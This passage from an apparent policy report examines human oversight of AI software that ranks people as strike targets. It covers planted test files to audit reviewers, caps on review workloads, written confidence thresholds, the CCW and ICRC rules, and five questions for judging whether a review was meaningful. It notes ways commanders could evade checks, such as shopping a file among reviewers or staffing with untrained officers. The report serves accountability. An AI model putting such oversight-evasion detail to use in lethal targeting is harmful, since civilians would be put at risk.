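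Required corroboration is the only measure in the table that could catch a wrong target even if every score were badly inflated. It can do so only if the army's rules exclude any source that draws on the model's own data.

Planted false targets are files that describe invented civilians as if the model had nominated them. If 20 reviewers each receive ten such files in a month and together approve 120 of the 200, they are missing 60% of the planted mistakes. The rate for one reviewer is much less certain, since someone who approves six of ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The method is therefore better for judging a unit than for punishing an individual. Because a planted file could lead to a real attack, software must remove it before it reaches anyone who can order one, and the file should never contain the location of a real home.

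Planted files also make approval rates easier to interpret. Suppose a unit's approval rate rises from 80% to 97% in two months while its typical review falls from 25 minutes to two. The model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. If they still catch 70% of the planted mistakes, an improved model is the more likely explanation. If they catch only 20%, they have become less careful. Review times are easy to fake, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

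A cap of 16 targets per eight-hour shift would give each reviewer half an hour per target. Twenty reviewers could then check 320 targets a day, and a commander who wanted 1,000 would have to find more reviewers or accept fewer targets. The commander could evade the cap by assigning untrained staff, but that would be harder under the formal qualifications and rigorous exams that Probasco and colleagues recommend for people who use these systems in lethal decisions. They name the training programme of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the American government, as an early leader in qualifying users.

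### What current rules require

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, does not appear to cover software that only ranks people for an officer. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as an American policy to ensure human oversight of the use of force. A Senate committee drafted firmer rules in June.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American-led statement from 2023, is broader but not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Under one provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This wording covers officers who approve targets proposed by software.

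The most detailed proposals come from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's December 2025 draft, calls for states to limit a weapon's types of target, its duration and area of operation, and the number of attacks it can carry out autonomously. It also calls for realistic testing, understandable interfaces, measures against automation bias and effective investigation of incidents. Another provision says that a weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. If a threshold counts as a mission parameter, this would stop software from lowering its own threshold, but a commander could still lower it.

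By the summer of 2026, the draft also contained requirements on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The chair said that the final report, which the group adopted on 4 September, requires control and human judgment and specifies how people should exercise them. But in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The final report may therefore lack some of the safeguards in the earlier drafts.

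States also disagree about what they adopted. Turkey's delegate said for the record, in another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standards. Russia's delegate said that states should decide for themselves what form control takes. The November conference set no mandate to negotiate a ban. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

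Even a binding treaty might not cover confidence scores. The September report defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this definition, read literally, may cover parts of a network merely because they can contribute to such an attack. Software that can send scores to an autonomous weapon might then need a legal review, although Sari says it is unclear whether states intended this. A program that can only send names to an officer would probably not be covered.

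The ICRC wants to go further and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank is much less likely to become civilian than a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and only civilians by the time a weapon strikes it. This proposal would keep membership scores from triggering autonomous attacks, but officers could still use the scores to approve strikes.

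The recommendations by Probasco and colleagues at CSET most closely fit the software this report covers, but they are not binding. Besides certification and exams, the researchers recommend a responsible-AI officer in military units and a central store of reports about AI errors and harms, some of which would be made public. In April 2025, the Department of Defense was still developing its own process for documenting such harms.

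### Whether to write the threshold down

One moral objection to putting a threshold in an order is that a general who signs a document allowing strikes on people who score 90 or above makes killing by statistics respectable. Kelman's work on authorisation suggests that official approval would weaken an officer's restraints. Officers could also treat the threshold as legal cover and, once a target's score meets it, stop looking for the further evidence that the law requires them to seek where feasible.

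But an unwritten threshold can do the same harm, and nobody can audit it because people can change it by phone. In Gaza, outsiders can't establish how often officers lowered the threshold, by how much, or how many people died as a result. If each change required a dated order, investigators would at least know whom to ask.

The case for writing down the threshold is therefore stronger wherever software already filters people by score. The objection is a good reason to word the order carefully. The order could say that nobody who scores below 90 goes forward and that a score above 90 never justifies a strike by itself. Anyone who thinks no score based on shared traits can justify killing should go further and ask for a ban on using such scores to nominate people, which would also have to be in writing.

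A secret log would only partly answer the objection, because a command that reviews only its own records can make a bad practice look orderly. Marijan asks for documentation that supports independent review, "not just internal record keeping". Armies have reason to hide their thresholds from an enemy, who could use them to avoid detection, but they could show them to a court, a parliamentary committee or an inspector with security clearance.

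### How to tell whether a review was meaningful

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that the human in the loop can be "ornamental rather than meaningful". Marijan says that people need training, time, authority and institutional support to evaluate a machine's recommendation. An investigator with access to the records could check for these with five questions:

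1. Did the officer have time to find a mistake? The investigator can give a file with a known error to equally trained officers, without a deadline, and measure how long they need. If most of them take 15 minutes and the real review lasted two, the officer had little chance of finding it.
2. Could she see the evidence, and did she look at it? The software's log should show whether she opened the underlying records, and the records should show their source and date.
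3. Does her reason still make sense without the score? If an investigator deletes "94" from the file and only a name and "adult male" remain, she had no other evidence to assess.
4. How often do reviewers refuse? If 10% of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and a careful review catches 80% of the mistakes, there should be at least 80 refusals. If there were only two, either the list was much more accurate than that or the reviewers were missing most of the errors.
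5. What happens after a refusal? An officer has little authority if her commander can pass the file to other reviewers until one of them approves it. Even if each reviewer independently rejects a wrong target 80% of the time, a commander who can try five of them has a 67% chance of getting an approval.
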